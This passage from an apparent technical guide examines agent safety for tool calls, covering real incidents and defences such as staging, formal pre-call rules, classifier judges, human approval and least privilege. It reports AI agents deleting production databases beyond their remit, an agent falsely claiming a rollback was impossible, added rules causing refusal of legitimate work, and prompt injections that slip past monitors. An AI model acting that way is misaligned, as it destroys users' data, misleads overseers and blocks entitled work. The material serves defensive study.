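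On Saturday morning, people came to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a backup that was three months old. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct newer bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. He had alerted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion. When he published his account more than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

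Railway's account, published after the recovery, is Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It reports that Railway has restored the database and that the customer has all its data back. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the recovery took two days. Abdelwahab confirms that the request came from an agent with a valid token, and that Railway's programming interface, or API, handled it like a request from any automated script.

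He also reveals that customers who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, the website where they manage their systems, had 48 hours to undo the deletion. When a program sent the same request through the API, Railway deleted the volume immediately, with no way to undo it.

The two men differ on other points.

| | Crane | Abdelwahab |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Railway offers no way to restrict what a token can do | Narrower tokens existed, but the process of creating one didn't make the choice obvious |
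| Backups | They were on the same volume, and the call deleted them too | The call made them look unavailable in the dashboard |
| Other copies | Railway may have no way to recover the data | Railway keeps separate backups at another site for disasters |

Crane quotes Railway's documentation, which warned that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy Railway used for the recovery, though it was probably the one at another site. He also doesn't explain why Railway couldn't give its customer an answer for more than 30 hours.

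Railway then changed the API so that it also keeps a deleted volume for 48 hours. In this approach, called soft deletion, the system marks the data as deleted and hides it, then erases it when the period ends. Railway's *Changelog #0288* attributes the change to this incident and describes the aim as preventing a script or an agent from wiping out data in a single request.

### Why the service matters more than the model

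If the same agent had sent the same request a week later, PocketOS would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion itself. That would have been ample, because Crane noticed within minutes. Whether the deletion could be undone depended on how Railway had built its API, not on the model, its instructions or its mistake.

Another customer had already lost data under the same API rule. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, somebody trying to resolve a conflict between two volumes used `volumeDelete` on the one with the production data. antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgres volume lost*, asked on Railway's support forum whether any copy survived. A Railway employee replied that the API deletes volumes immediately and permanently, and that the 48 hours applied only to the dashboard. The thread ends without a recovery. Railway might still have been able to find a copy, since it says its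 disaster backups cover every customer. Recovery may therefore also depend on how hard the provider looks, which a customer can't plan on.

A model's judgment about whether an action can be undone is unreliable. Vanlightly describes an earlier case in which Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's production database during a freeze on all changes. The agent reported that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered his data. PocketOS's agent made the opposite mistake and treated deleting the volume as harmless. In both cases, the information was available from the service, but the agent either hadn't checked it or had got it wrong.

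Other deletions have reportedly ended worse. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that a show lost a finished season and months of work after an agent got access to the production server.

Abdelwahab advises against expecting an agent to repair its own mistakes, even though it can work much faster than a person. In his experience, an agent that has made a mistake tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse. He gives no figures, but the concern is reasonable, because an agent that misunderstood which volume it was deleting may also misunderstand which backup to restore. A compensating transaction in a saga is safer in this respect because a programmer wrote it beforehand.

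Soft deletion helps only if somebody notices the mistake before the retention period ends. Anthropic took about three months to discover the first of its models' intrusions into real companies, and a 48-hour delay would have expired long before that. The delay also fails if the agent's token allows permanent deletion. And a restored database lacks any records made while it was missing. PocketOS's customers had spent two days working from old data, so somebody presumably had to combine the bookings they had made since Friday with the recovered ones.

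### How many calls are irreversible?

The best available estimate of the share of actions that can't be undone is 0.8%, from Anthropic's sample of tool calls. About 80% of the calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. Anthropic expects the true level of human oversight to be lower, because it used Claude to classify the calls, and Claude often labeled calls as involving a person when they didn't.

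If the 0.8% is roughly right, a developer could hold back every irreversible call and leave more than 99 in 100 calls untouched. But the share varies greatly between businesses. The many software projects in the sample probably lower the overall figure, because an agent may edit the same file dozens of times, and each edit counted as a separate call. At the shop, one of the three calls made in handling the complaint about the broken mug sent an email, which can't be undone.

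Irreversible calls also add up over a long task, as errors do. At this rate, a task with 200 calls would contain 1.6 of them on average. Most would be correct, such as an email the customer was expecting, but an error in any of them would be permanent.

The PocketOS case raises a more basic doubt about the figure. Railway's API change made a `volumeDelete` deletion reversible without changing the text of the request. Unless the text around a call happened to say how long the service keeps deleted data, Claude had to guess whether the call could be undone. It could have erred in either direction, because the call itself doesn't show whether a backup exists.

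### Why output has to wait

Engineers who build fault-tolerant computers have long known that a computer can restore its own state but not the outside world's, a difficulty they call the output commit problem. A fault-tolerant computer regularly saves its state and, after a crash, resumes from the last saved state. Suppose a bank's computer saves its state at 10:00, tells a cash machine at 10:01 to pay out 100 euros, and crashes at 10:02. It restarts with the state from 10:00, which doesn't include the withdrawal, but the customer still has the money. If the program repeats its work, the machine may pay out another 100 euros.

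The solution is to delay the instruction to the cash machine until the computer has stored enough information that no crash can return it to a point before the payment. Changes inside the computer don't have to wait, because the computer can roll them back.

This keeps the bank from losing the record of a payment, but it doesn't prevent a wrong payment. If the customer asked for 10 euros and the program wrote 100, the computer will record that it paid out 100. A developer who wants to prevent wrong payments can use the same delay to run a check. Staging means holding a side effect back, or applying it to a copy, until it passes a check.

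Cordon, the system that Chen and colleagues presented in June 2026, uses both forms of staging. It applies changes to local files to a copy, and it puts messages and other outside effects in an outbox. The check covers the whole task rather than a single call. The paper's main example is an agent that investigates why a company's service has failed:

1. The agent reads the service's logs, which happen to contain a secret key. Cordon records the logs as a source of secret information.
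2. The agent summarises the logs. Cordon records that the summary came from them.
3. The agent writes a note about the repair. Cordon saves it in a copy of the workspace. The agent sees the note when it looks there, but nobody else does.
4. The agent sends the summary to the team's chat channel. Cordon places the message in the outbox, together with its destination and a record of where its content came from.
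5. Cordon checks the task as a whole. It finds a path from the secret key through the summary to the message, and checks whether the agent may send such information to that channel.

If the check succeeds, Cordon moves the note into the real workspace and releases the message. Otherwise it discards the note and cancels the message. It can also hold the message until a person decides whether to release it. Each approval covers only one action, one destination and a limited period.

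Each of the agent's calls looks normal on its own, since an agent has to read logs to find a fault and teams expect to hear about it. Together, the calls can leak a secret key from the logs through the summary, so Chen and colleagues check the whole task rather than each call. They treat the summary as derived from the key even if the key no longer appears in it. This catches paraphrases that a filter searching for exact strings would miss, but it may also hold up a summary that reveals nothing.

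GoEX, an earlier system from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2024, relied more on recovery. It let a model's action run, and a person could then judge the result and undo it. For actions that couldn't be undone, GoEX aimed to limit the possible damage. Reviewing actions afterwards is convenient where a good undo exists, since people often find it easier to judge a result than a proposal. Cordon's outbox is safer for actions such as emailing a customer, which are hard to undo.

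### How Cordon performed

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks that each led to a harmful effect, in areas such as programming, office work and customer support. The agent was a commercial product running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They compared Cordon with an unprotected agent and with "adapters", their own imitations of existing kinds of defence, such as output filters, sandboxes and checks on individual calls.

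| Protection | Stopped before commit | Detected only afterwards | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Adapters built on existing defences | 14 | 5 | 26 |
| Cordon | 45 | 0 | 0 |

A perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers who built Cordon also built the tasks. They combined nine kinds of defence with five kinds of risk that Cordon's rules address, such as secrets in outgoing messages and mass deletions. Any risk they hadn't thought of would be missing from both the tasks and the rules. Each task tested only one kind of defence, so a developer who combined several might stop more than 14. Even so, the test shows fairly convincingly that staging can stop effects that are hard to recognise in advance.

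In one task, an agent follows a setup note and runs what looks like a routine helper program. The program adds a line to a file that controls remote access to the computer. Checking the command would reveal only the helper's name. Cordon runs the program on a copy of the files, finds the changed file and discards the change. In another task, an agent cleans up a folder it is allowed to use, but its command would delete far more files than the policy permits. Cordon counts the deletions in the copy before any real file is deleted.

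The copy also gives a cleaner rollback than version control. The researchers ran 15 trials in which a scripted agent made a mistake, then tested whether work could continue after recovery. With Cordon, it could in all 15, and the rollback took about four milliseconds. With the `restore` and `reset` commands of Git, the most widely used version control system, work couldn't continue in any of them. Those commands left behind files that Git wasn't tracking. Adding a clean-up command raised the number to 12, and the remaining failures involved changed file permissions, which Git hadn't restored. A shop that relies on version control for its product descriptions can restore the text, but perhaps not everything else an agent changed.

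A system that blocks every action would also have stopped all 45 harmful effects. To test whether Cordon interferes with ordinary work, Chen and colleagues ran it on parts of two standard tests. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service, the agent completed 90.0% of the tasks with Cordon and 87.5% without it, a difference the researchers attribute to chance. On Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line tasks, the agent completed all of them with and without Cordon. These results suggest that Cordon rarely blocks legitimate work, though they don't include a count of false alarms.

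### What staging costs, and where it stops

Holding actions back for approval can slow a task down. When an automatic policy approved everything that Cordon held back, the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6. When the policy rejected everything risky, the average fell to 23.6 seconds because many tasks ended early. Neither figure is much use for predicting a shop's own delay, because harmless tasks don't end early and an owner who is at lunch may need an hour to approve a refund. Customers can usually wait an hour for 50 euros, but an agent that trades shares or shuts down an overheating machine can't wait that long.

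Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Cordon can't undo an outside effect after it is released from the outbox, and can then only support an audit or compensation. Local changes take effect together, but messages leave one at a time. If a task sends five emails and the fourth fails, three customers have already received theirs. The developer then needs something like a saga, with a correction ready for each message.

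Cordon also can't hold back an effect it can't detect. It either rejects tools whose effects it can't observe or records that those effects crossed the boundary, but a record doesn't reverse the action. The agent at PocketOS contacted Railway with an ordinary command-line program. Cordon blocks network access for commands by default, so it would probably have stopped that request. If the developer had listed Railway as a permitted address, the result would have depended on whether Cordon identified the request as a deletion.

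Some tasks can't continue without a real reply. If `issue_refund` puts the payment in an outbox, the agent doesn't learn whether the provider will accept it. It can tell the customer that the refund is waiting, but it can't give her the provider's reference number. Some services offer an intermediate step. A hotel, for example, can reserve an amount on a guest's card and collect it days later, so it learns at once that the card works, before any money moves. Where no such step exists, the developer has to divide the task, check the first part, and release it, after which it can't be rolled back. The agent can then continue with the real reply.

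A `fetch_page` request can itself do harm, because the page's address can carry a customer's data to a stranger. An outbox could hold the request back, but then the agent wouldn't get the page. The shop has to decide whether to allow the request before it goes out, based only on the proposed call and the conversation so far.

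## What does checking each call before it runs achieve?

When the agent proposes a refund of 500 euros for the 50-euro coffee pot, a fixed rule, a second model or an employee can stop the call before it reaches the payment provider. The rule compares the refund with the price, the model checks the conversation to see whether the customer asked for this refund, and the employee reviews the call and approves or rejects it. All three would probably catch this mistake, but each misses other mistakes and has different drawbacks for the shop.

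### Fixed rules

The shop could start with a rule that a refund can't exceed what the customer paid. Before the harness runs `issue_refund`, a few lines of code look up the order in the shop's database, find a price of 50 euros and reject the call for a 500-euro refund. The code has to fetch the price itself, because if the model supplied it in the call, the model could write 500 there too.

Rules can also use the history of an order. The agent that split an 80-euro refund into two payments of 40 euros kept each payment below the owner's 50-euro limit. A rule that applied the limit to the total refunded on an order would have rejected the second payment.

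Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, built a pre-call check from rules like these. They write the rules in Lean, a programming language in which people can also prove theorems about their programs. LeanGuard decides on each call as follows:

allow ⇔ (p_1 ∨ … ∨ p_k) ∧ (r_1 ∧ … ∧ r_m) ∧ (¬f_1 ∧ … ∧ ¬f_n) ∧ ErrorFree

A permit *p* marks a kind of action that the agent may take, a requirement *r* is a condition that must hold, and a forbid *f* rules an action out. A call runs only if at least one permit applies, every requirement holds, no forbid applies, and LeanGuard evaluates all of these rules without an error. For example, the refund doesn't run if the database fails to return the order's price.

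LeanGuard takes its facts from a snapshot of the database and from its own record of earlier calls. It ignores text in tool results, so a planted note claiming that the customer has agreed doesn't affect its decision. Rules can refer to the record, for example to require that the agent has read an order's status before changing the order, or to allow only one exchange per order. LeanGuard records each approved call before the tool runs, so if the payment provider never answers, the agent can't simply repeat a refund that it is allowed to make only once.

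The researchers proved that LeanGuard's decisions always match the formal meaning of its rules. This excludes programming errors that would make it misapply a rule, but it doesn't show that the rules are well chosen.

### How LeanGuard performed

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service at a shop, an airline and a phone company. Their policies contain 45 rules for 43 tools. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 tasks under three conditions, for 1,390 runs per condition. In the first, the agent had no guard. In the second, when LeanGuard blocked a call, it returned only a notice that the call hadn't run. In the third, the notice also named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm.

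| | No guard | LeanGuard, bare denial | LeanGuard with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that ran and changed something | At least 33, in 28 runs | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Runs in which a model judge found a broken policy | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

The zeros are true by construction, because "forbidden" means forbidden by LeanGuard's own rules, and LeanGuard runs only the calls those rules allow. The 33 is a minimum because the researchers found these calls by replaying the unguarded runs afterwards, when they could no longer check whether the customer had consented.

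When denials came with feedback, task completion fell by 1.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). When denials came without feedback, it fell by 3.8 points, which probably wasn't chance (p = 0.007). The drop was larger than average in the retail tasks, where completion fell from 73.9% to 66.0% even with feedback.

Feedback helped partly because agents tend to try again when a call is denied without explanation. The model with two billion parameters made 271 blocked calls for 141 different actions without feedback, and 144 blocked calls for 104 actions with it. Lean also searched for a small change that would make a denied call acceptable. It found one for 88 of the 252 calls with a wrong argument, usually within two milliseconds, and 64 of those changes redirected a refund to the customer's original payment method. LeanGuard doesn't yet offer such corrections to a running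 agent.

These are small models, and a stronger one may propose fewer unauthorised calls for a guard to block. In *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 proposed nothing unauthorised in 288 runs, so the test couldn't show whether the guard worked. But those runs used only 24 different tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that large commercial models exceeded their authorisation in a substantial share of tasks designed to make them do so, so dropping the check would be premature.

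Sankar and colleagues also ran LeanGuard on DTap, a collection of attacks on agents. Attacks placed directly in the request succeeded in 57.9% of runs without the guard and 5.9% with it. For attacks hidden in other material, the rate fell from 22.3% to 3.8%. But the agents had permission only to read, so the guard also blocked changes that legitimate tasks required, and completion of those tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. For the phone company's tasks, which rarely required changes, completion stayed at 75% while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

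LeanGuard allowed no call that changed anything in any of the 289 attacks that still succeeded. The harm was in the agent's text, such as a misreported bill or a manipulated diagnosis. Checking tool calls can't prevent this kind of harm, so an organization that worries about what its agent tells people also needs to filter the agent's answers.

Rules work worst for tools that run code. The earlier script that searches a command for `rm -rf` would miss `r=rm; $r -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes the same directory. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) gives a similar example and describes software that converts such disguised commands to their ordinary form before applying its rules. LeanGuard instead refuses any call whose effect it can't determine. Such calls made up 13% of those it stopped in the DTap attacks. Refusing them is safe, but an agent that writes software would get little done if it couldn't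 run shell commands.

### A second model as judge

Some conditions are hard to write as a rule. For example, the customer whose mugs keep arriving broken might want a refund for one order or for all three, and comparing numbers can't show which. A second model can read his message and judge whether it authorizes the proposed call.

Claude Code has had such a judge since Anthropic introduced its "auto mode" in March 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the procedure:

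1. Calls that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run immediately. So do edits to files in the current project, since the developer can review them through version control.
2. A classifier, which is another Claude model, examines every other call. It first gives a yes-or-no verdict and has instructions to block when in doubt.
3. If that verdict is to block, the classifier reasons through the case and decides again.
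4. If it still blocks the call, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence its decision, and instructions hidden in white text on a web page don't reach it. Anthropic calls this part of the system the "output layer", although it checks each call before it runs.

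In Anthropic's tests, the full procedure wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real calls from the company's own staff. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders, and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. The 17% is the most relevant figure here, but it comes from only about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

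In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, a user says "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the agent overwrites the history of the shared code, which the user didn't ask for. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

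A low rate of successful attacks doesn't by itself show that a judge works. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. None of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But with the safeguards off, the average success rate against them was only 0.09%, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. The effect was much clearer with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review.

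*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested model judges on more ordinary errors. Most of the researchers work for Vectara, which sells a platform for agents. They wrote 580 scenarios in areas such as customer service, email and finance, with simulated tools. Before each step, Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked whether the arguments were valid, whether the agent had skipped a necessary tool, and whether the call was unnecessary. If a call failed a check, the agent could revise it up to twice. If it still failed, the system blocked it and alerted a person.

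With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, 30 of the 151 scenarios that failed without the checks succeeded with them. Only two of the 429 that succeeded without the checks failed with them. Across six models, the checks raised the overall score by 2.8 to 7.7 points.

Four in five failures remained, but a scenario also counted as a failure if the agent gave a wrong answer or left out a step, so the judge did not necessarily miss four in five dangerous calls. Leaving out steps was the most common error among the stronger models. The evaluation may also have favoured checks carried out by Claude Sonnet 4.5, because that model helped to write the scenarios and marked the results. People agreed with its marks in 56 of 60 sampled cases.

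A judge's verdict also has to take effect. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that existing guard models detected an average of 58.57% of prompt injections. Even when a guard detected the risk, the agent usually carried out the attack. The researchers had passed the guards' findings back to the agent as text, which it could ignore. At the shop, the harness should block the call even if the agent ignores the warning.

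Blocking a call by ending the run can also stop the legitimate task. If the harness ends the run when white text on the courier's page makes the agent propose an email, the customer's order history isn't leaked, but she doesn't learn where her parcel is. Sun and colleagues therefore trained a judge with a third verdict, after which the agent must revise its plan and keep the legitimate part. Across four agent models, the average success rate of injections fell from 74.45% to 10.42%, and completion of the legitimate tasks rose from 28.45% to 68.60%.

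### Advice is not a check

In *AgentGuard*, Dai and Wang (2026) derived 15 rules, such as not weakening a test to make it pass, from 461 records of coding agents going wrong. Their software adds the relevant rules to the agent's instructions before the agent acts. The software does not intercept calls, so it is not a pre-call check, though the two are easy to confuse.

Claude Haiku 4.5, running in Claude Code, attempted each of 100 tasks three times with the rules and three times without. Each task contained a deliberate trap, such as an unsafe request or a missing file.

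| | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with abnormal behaviour | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Runs that completed all legitimate work | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Runs that refused legitimate work | 0% | 19.3% |
| Fully successful runs | 21.7% | 35.0% |

The advice clearly helped, although the reviewers could see which runs had received it. But 80 of the 300 runs still went wrong, because an agent that ignored a rule could act anyway.

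Advice may also help strong models less. In *Guardian Agent Bench*, adding general safety instructions changed the scores of Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro by less than half a point. Dai and Wang's rules were far more specific, and their model was smaller, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Advice added only 2.5% to the average cost of a run in Dai and Wang's test, and a developer can use it alongside a check that stops calls.

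### A person's approval

In OpenAI's kit for building agents, a developer can require approval for a tool by setting `needsApproval: true` in its definition. The cycle OpenAI describes is the same as for the cancelled order. When the model writes a call to `issue_refund` for 500 euros, the kit records an interruption instead of running the function, and returns the pending call and a saved state to the shop's application. The application shows the call to an employee, who approves or rejects it. The application then resumes the run from the saved state, and the function runs only if she approved the call.

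To check a refund, the employee needs to see at least the amount, the order and the customer's complaint. OpenAI's sample code prints the name of the pending tool and then approves every call automatically. That is fine for a demonstration, but a shop that copied it would have no human check. Even if the developer added an approval button, an employee who saw only "Approval required: issue_refund" couldn't tell that the amount was ten times too high.

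Her approval should also cover only what she saw. LeanGuard ties each confirmation to the exact call and to the state of the relevant data, and accepts it only once. Without these limits, an approval for 50 euros could release a payment of 500, or the same payment twice.

People who approve many requests tend to stop reading them, which is called approval fatigue. Claude Code originally asked before every command and file change. Anthropic reported in its account of auto mode that users accepted 93% of these requests, and gave a figure of 97% in its August 2026 announcement. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfectly careful user would approve 99% of commands if 99% were harmless.

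Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with an obviously dangerous command. The testers rejected it in 143 cases, or 13.6%, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

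The 13.6% may be too pessimistic for a shop. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the study's test environment, and an owner would probably look harder at a payment from her own account. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was making automatic approval the default. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% within a session is hard to explain without fatigue, which suggests that the shop should rarely ask its employees for approval.

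Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of requests about individual actions. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than danger, but people are at least reading the plans. Despite its results, Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

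### Ten thousand calls a day

Suppose a large retailer's agents make 10,000 write calls a day, and 10 of those calls are wrong. The table compares a perfect filter on the final answer with several checks that run before each call. The last two rows use the error rates Anthropic measured for its classifier. Those rates could be quite different for refunds.

| Check | Wrong calls that run | Correct calls held up |
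|---|---|---|
| Perfect filter on the answer | 10 | 0 |
| Pre-call check that catches 90% and wrongly blocks 1% | 1 | About 100 |
| Anthropic's classifier, first verdict only | 0.7 | About 850 |
| Anthropic's classifier, full procedure | 1.7 | About 40 |

The output filter finds all ten errors, but only after all ten calls have run. A check before each call would prevent five of those calls even if it caught only half the errors.

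The right-hand column shows the drawback of checking. The check in the second row stops about 109 calls a day, of which nine are wrong, so an employee who reviews them will find eleven out of twelve are fine. At a minute each, the reviews take her just under two hours. If she gets used to pressing "approve" and catches only six of the nine, four wrong calls run in total, the three she misses and one that the check didn't stop.

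Having people review all 10,000 calls would be worse. At ten seconds per call, it would take almost 28 hours of work a day. If the reviewers caught errors as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, about eight or nine of the ten wrong calls would still run.

Whether 100 delays are worth nine prevented errors depends on what the errors cost. If each is an overpayment of 450 euros, the check saves about 4,000 euros a day for two hours of work. If they are typing errors in product descriptions, the retailer would do better to correct them afterwards. A sensible arrangement is to use rules for the clear cases, a model for the ambiguous ones, and people for the few calls that are both doubtful and expensive to get wrong.

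### What gets past a pre-call check

A call can satisfy the rules and still have the wrong target. If the model confuses the customer's mug with her teapot and refunds 18.50 euros on the teapot's order, the call satisfies both of the shop's rules, because the order is hers and the amount is less than she paid. Anthropic describes a user who wrote "cancel my job" and an agent that picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode is designed to block such guesses, but its classifier doesn't receive tool results, so it can't distinguish a job name the agent looked up, such as abc123, from one it invented. Anthropic accepts this weakness because withholding the results protects against planted text.

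At PocketOS, the call to delete a volume was well formed and carried a valid token. A rule that only checked whether the volume existed would have allowed the call. To block it, the rule would have needed a reliable list of the volumes that held live data, which somebody would have had to keep up to date.

Harm can also come from several calls that each look harmless. An agent might read a file of passwords, convert it to another format and send the result to a website. Yang adds a component that records the session and checks it for seven dangerous sequences, including this one. That should catch those seven, but an agent or an attacker can find others. Cordon checks the whole task while its effects are on hold, which depends less on predicting the order of the steps.

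Another problem arises when something changes between the check and the call. Suppose the check confirms at 14:02:03 that nobody has refunded the coffee pot. A second later, an employee refunds it by hand. At 14:02:05 the harness runs the call, and the shop has refunded the customer twice. Engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. *Mind the Gap: Time-of-Check to Time-of-Use Vulnerabilities in LLM-Enabled Agents* (2025), which is unrelated to Cartagena and Teixeira's paper of almost the same name, studies cases in which an agent reads something in one step and relies on it in a later one.

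The paper introduces a set of 66 tasks for testing this. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that three defences together reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8%, a modest improvement. The defences were rewriting the user's request, watching for changes in the data, and merging tools so that less time passes between reading and acting. The survey adds that the same flaw is common in agents that operate a web browser, since a page can change after the agent has planned its next click.

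Human approval widens the gap, because a call may wait hours for approval. The shop should repeat the important checks when the call finally runs. The safest place for these checks is inside `issue_refund`, which can lock the order, confirm that nobody has refunded it, record the new refund and only then contact the payment provider. An employee who tries to refund the same order in the meantime has to wait for the lock, and then sees that a refund is already under way.

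Finally, the policy may be incomplete. Suppose a customer orders a 50-euro coffee pot and an 80-euro teapot together, and only the pot arrives broken. A refund of 130 euros doesn't exceed what she paid for the order, so the shop's first rule allows it. The developer meant to cap refunds at the price of the broken item but wrote the price of the order. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that LeanGuard's proofs can't reveal a missing or incorrect rule either. They translated only those parts of the written policies that software can enforce on tool calls. A language model drafted the rules, and people corrected them.

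A policy can also leave out a permission the agent needs. In LeanGuard's medical tests, the agent had no permission to register patients. Most later steps required a registered patient, and the agent completed 0.3% of its legitimate tasks.

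## How far does limiting tools and permissions go?

A pre-call check can stop a bad call only if it detects it. The shop can also build its systems so that some bad calls can't succeed. An agent with no refund tool and no access to the payment provider's key can't pay out money, whether its model makes a mistake or follows instructions hidden in white text on a web page.

Limiting tools and permissions follows a rule that security engineers call least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task needs. OWASP recommends several such limits against excessive agency, and each prevents some of the shop's wrong refunds and emails but not others.

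### OWASP's measures at the shop

The simplest measure is to give the agent fewer tools, and OWASP warns about those that a developer tried out, replaced and forgot to remove. The shop could use one agent without `issue_refund` for questions about parcels and another without `fetch_page` for refunds. White text on the courier's page then reaches only an agent that can't pay anyone. But if the parcel agent has `send_email`, it can still send a customer's order history to a stranger, and the refund agent can still refund 500 euros for a 50-euro coffee pot.

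Narrower tools deal with both of these. The developer can replace `issue_refund` with `refund_item`, which takes an order number and an item and looks up the price itself. The model then can't enter an amount such as 500. A tool called `message_customer` could take an order number and a message, and send the message to the address stored with that order. The model can no longer use an address from the white text, but it can still refund the teapot instead of the mug, or send the message to the wrong customer.

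OWASP advises against open-ended tools, such as one that fetches any web address. The shop could replace `fetch_page` with `track_parcel`, which contacts only the courier and returns one of a few fixed words, such as "delivered". White text would then never reach the model, and the model couldn't put a customer's street into a request to a stranger's computer. But the agent would lose useful information, such as a courier's note that the parcel was crushed.

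*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* says developers should also apply least privilege to the amount of data a tool returns to the model. If `look_up_order` returns the items and prices but leaves out the customer's address, the agent can't leak the address.

Developers can narrow permissions by restricting the accounts and keys that the tools use. In OWASP's example, an agent that recommends purchases can read the table of products, but can't change it or open any other table. At the shop, `look_up_order` could use an account that can only read orders. If a developer later replaces that tool with `sql_query` on the same account, the database will still reject any query that deletes orders. The token at PocketOS was created for managing domain names but had no such limit, so it could delete a volume. But an agent that is allowed to read every order can still show one customer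 another's purchases.

The harness can prevent that by logging in to the database as the customer instead of as the shop. If the model invents order number 48200 and that order belongs to someone else, the lookup fails. But the man with the broken mugs can still receive three refunds when he wanted one, because all three orders are his.

The customer's identity can't authorise a refund, though, because she has no right to pay herself from the shop's account. Something acting for the shop has to decide whether to refund her.

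### Why the called system has to decide

OWASP recommends putting that decision in the system that receives the request, "rather than relying on an LLM to decide". The shop could run a small refund service and give only that service the payment provider's key. The harness sends the service the logged-in customer's identity, and the model supplies the order and the item. The service pays only if the order belongs to that customer and included the item, and the item was delivered within the last 30 days and hasn't already been refunded.

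The harness could run the same checks, but only on requests that go through it. A second agent, an old script or an employee's program might contact the payment provider directly. The agent at PocketOS used a command-line program, so a check attached to a deletion tool would never have run. If only the refund service holds the key, every refund has to go through that service. Anderson required the same of a reference monitor, and OWASP calls it complete mediation. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, Google's advice for app developers, likewise tells them to have the services behind an app double-check every request from a model.

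Telling an agent never to refund more than the price of the item is not a reliable substitute for limiting its tools and permissions, because the model processes that instruction as text, along with everything else it reads. NCC Group, a security consultancy, describes an instruction to a model as "much more a suggestion" in *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with other government agencies, also warns that agents may bypass system-level instructions.

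A developer also cannot count on a model to choose the least powerful tool available. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 544 simulated tasks, each with six tools that could each do the job, three weaker and three more powerful. To answer a question about a calendar, for example, a model might choose between a tool that reads the calendar and one that also opens emails and files. The weaker tools returned temporary errors, such as a lost connection, and the researchers counted how often a model used a more powerful tool before trying all three weaker ones.

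Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of tasks. The highest rate was 64.9%, for the small open model Qwen3-8B, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. GPT-5.2 began with a more powerful tool in only 5 tasks, but switched to one in 13 tasks after one weaker tool failed, and in 35 after two failed. The count is strict, since an agent that has seen two tools fail has some reason to doubt the third, but a lost connection doesn't justify using an administrator's account. Yang and colleagues found that instructions in the prompt gave only limited help after such errors. Training the models to prefer weaker tools worked much better, but a developer who leaves out the powerful tools doesn't have to rely on the model's preference.

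### Designs that limit what untrusted text can influence

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six ways to build agents that have to read untrusted text and also take actions. They assume that an injection will succeed, so their designs restrict what it can do instead of trying to detect it. In all six, once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action.

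In the action-selector pattern, the model reads the customer's message and selects an action from a fixed list. The shop's list might contain "show the status of my parcel", "send me a return label" and "refund a broken item". The harness runs the action and sends the result straight to the customer. The model never reads the result, so text on the courier's page can't influence the model. But the agent can't look up an order and then decide what to do, and it has to turn away any request the developer didn't foresee. The customer's own message can still make the model select the wrong action, so every action on the list has to be safe for any customer to trigger.

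The plan-then-execute pattern lets the model read results, but only after it has committed to a list of calls. Suppose a customer asks the agent to email her the latest news of her parcel. Before opening the courier's page, the model writes a plan with two steps:

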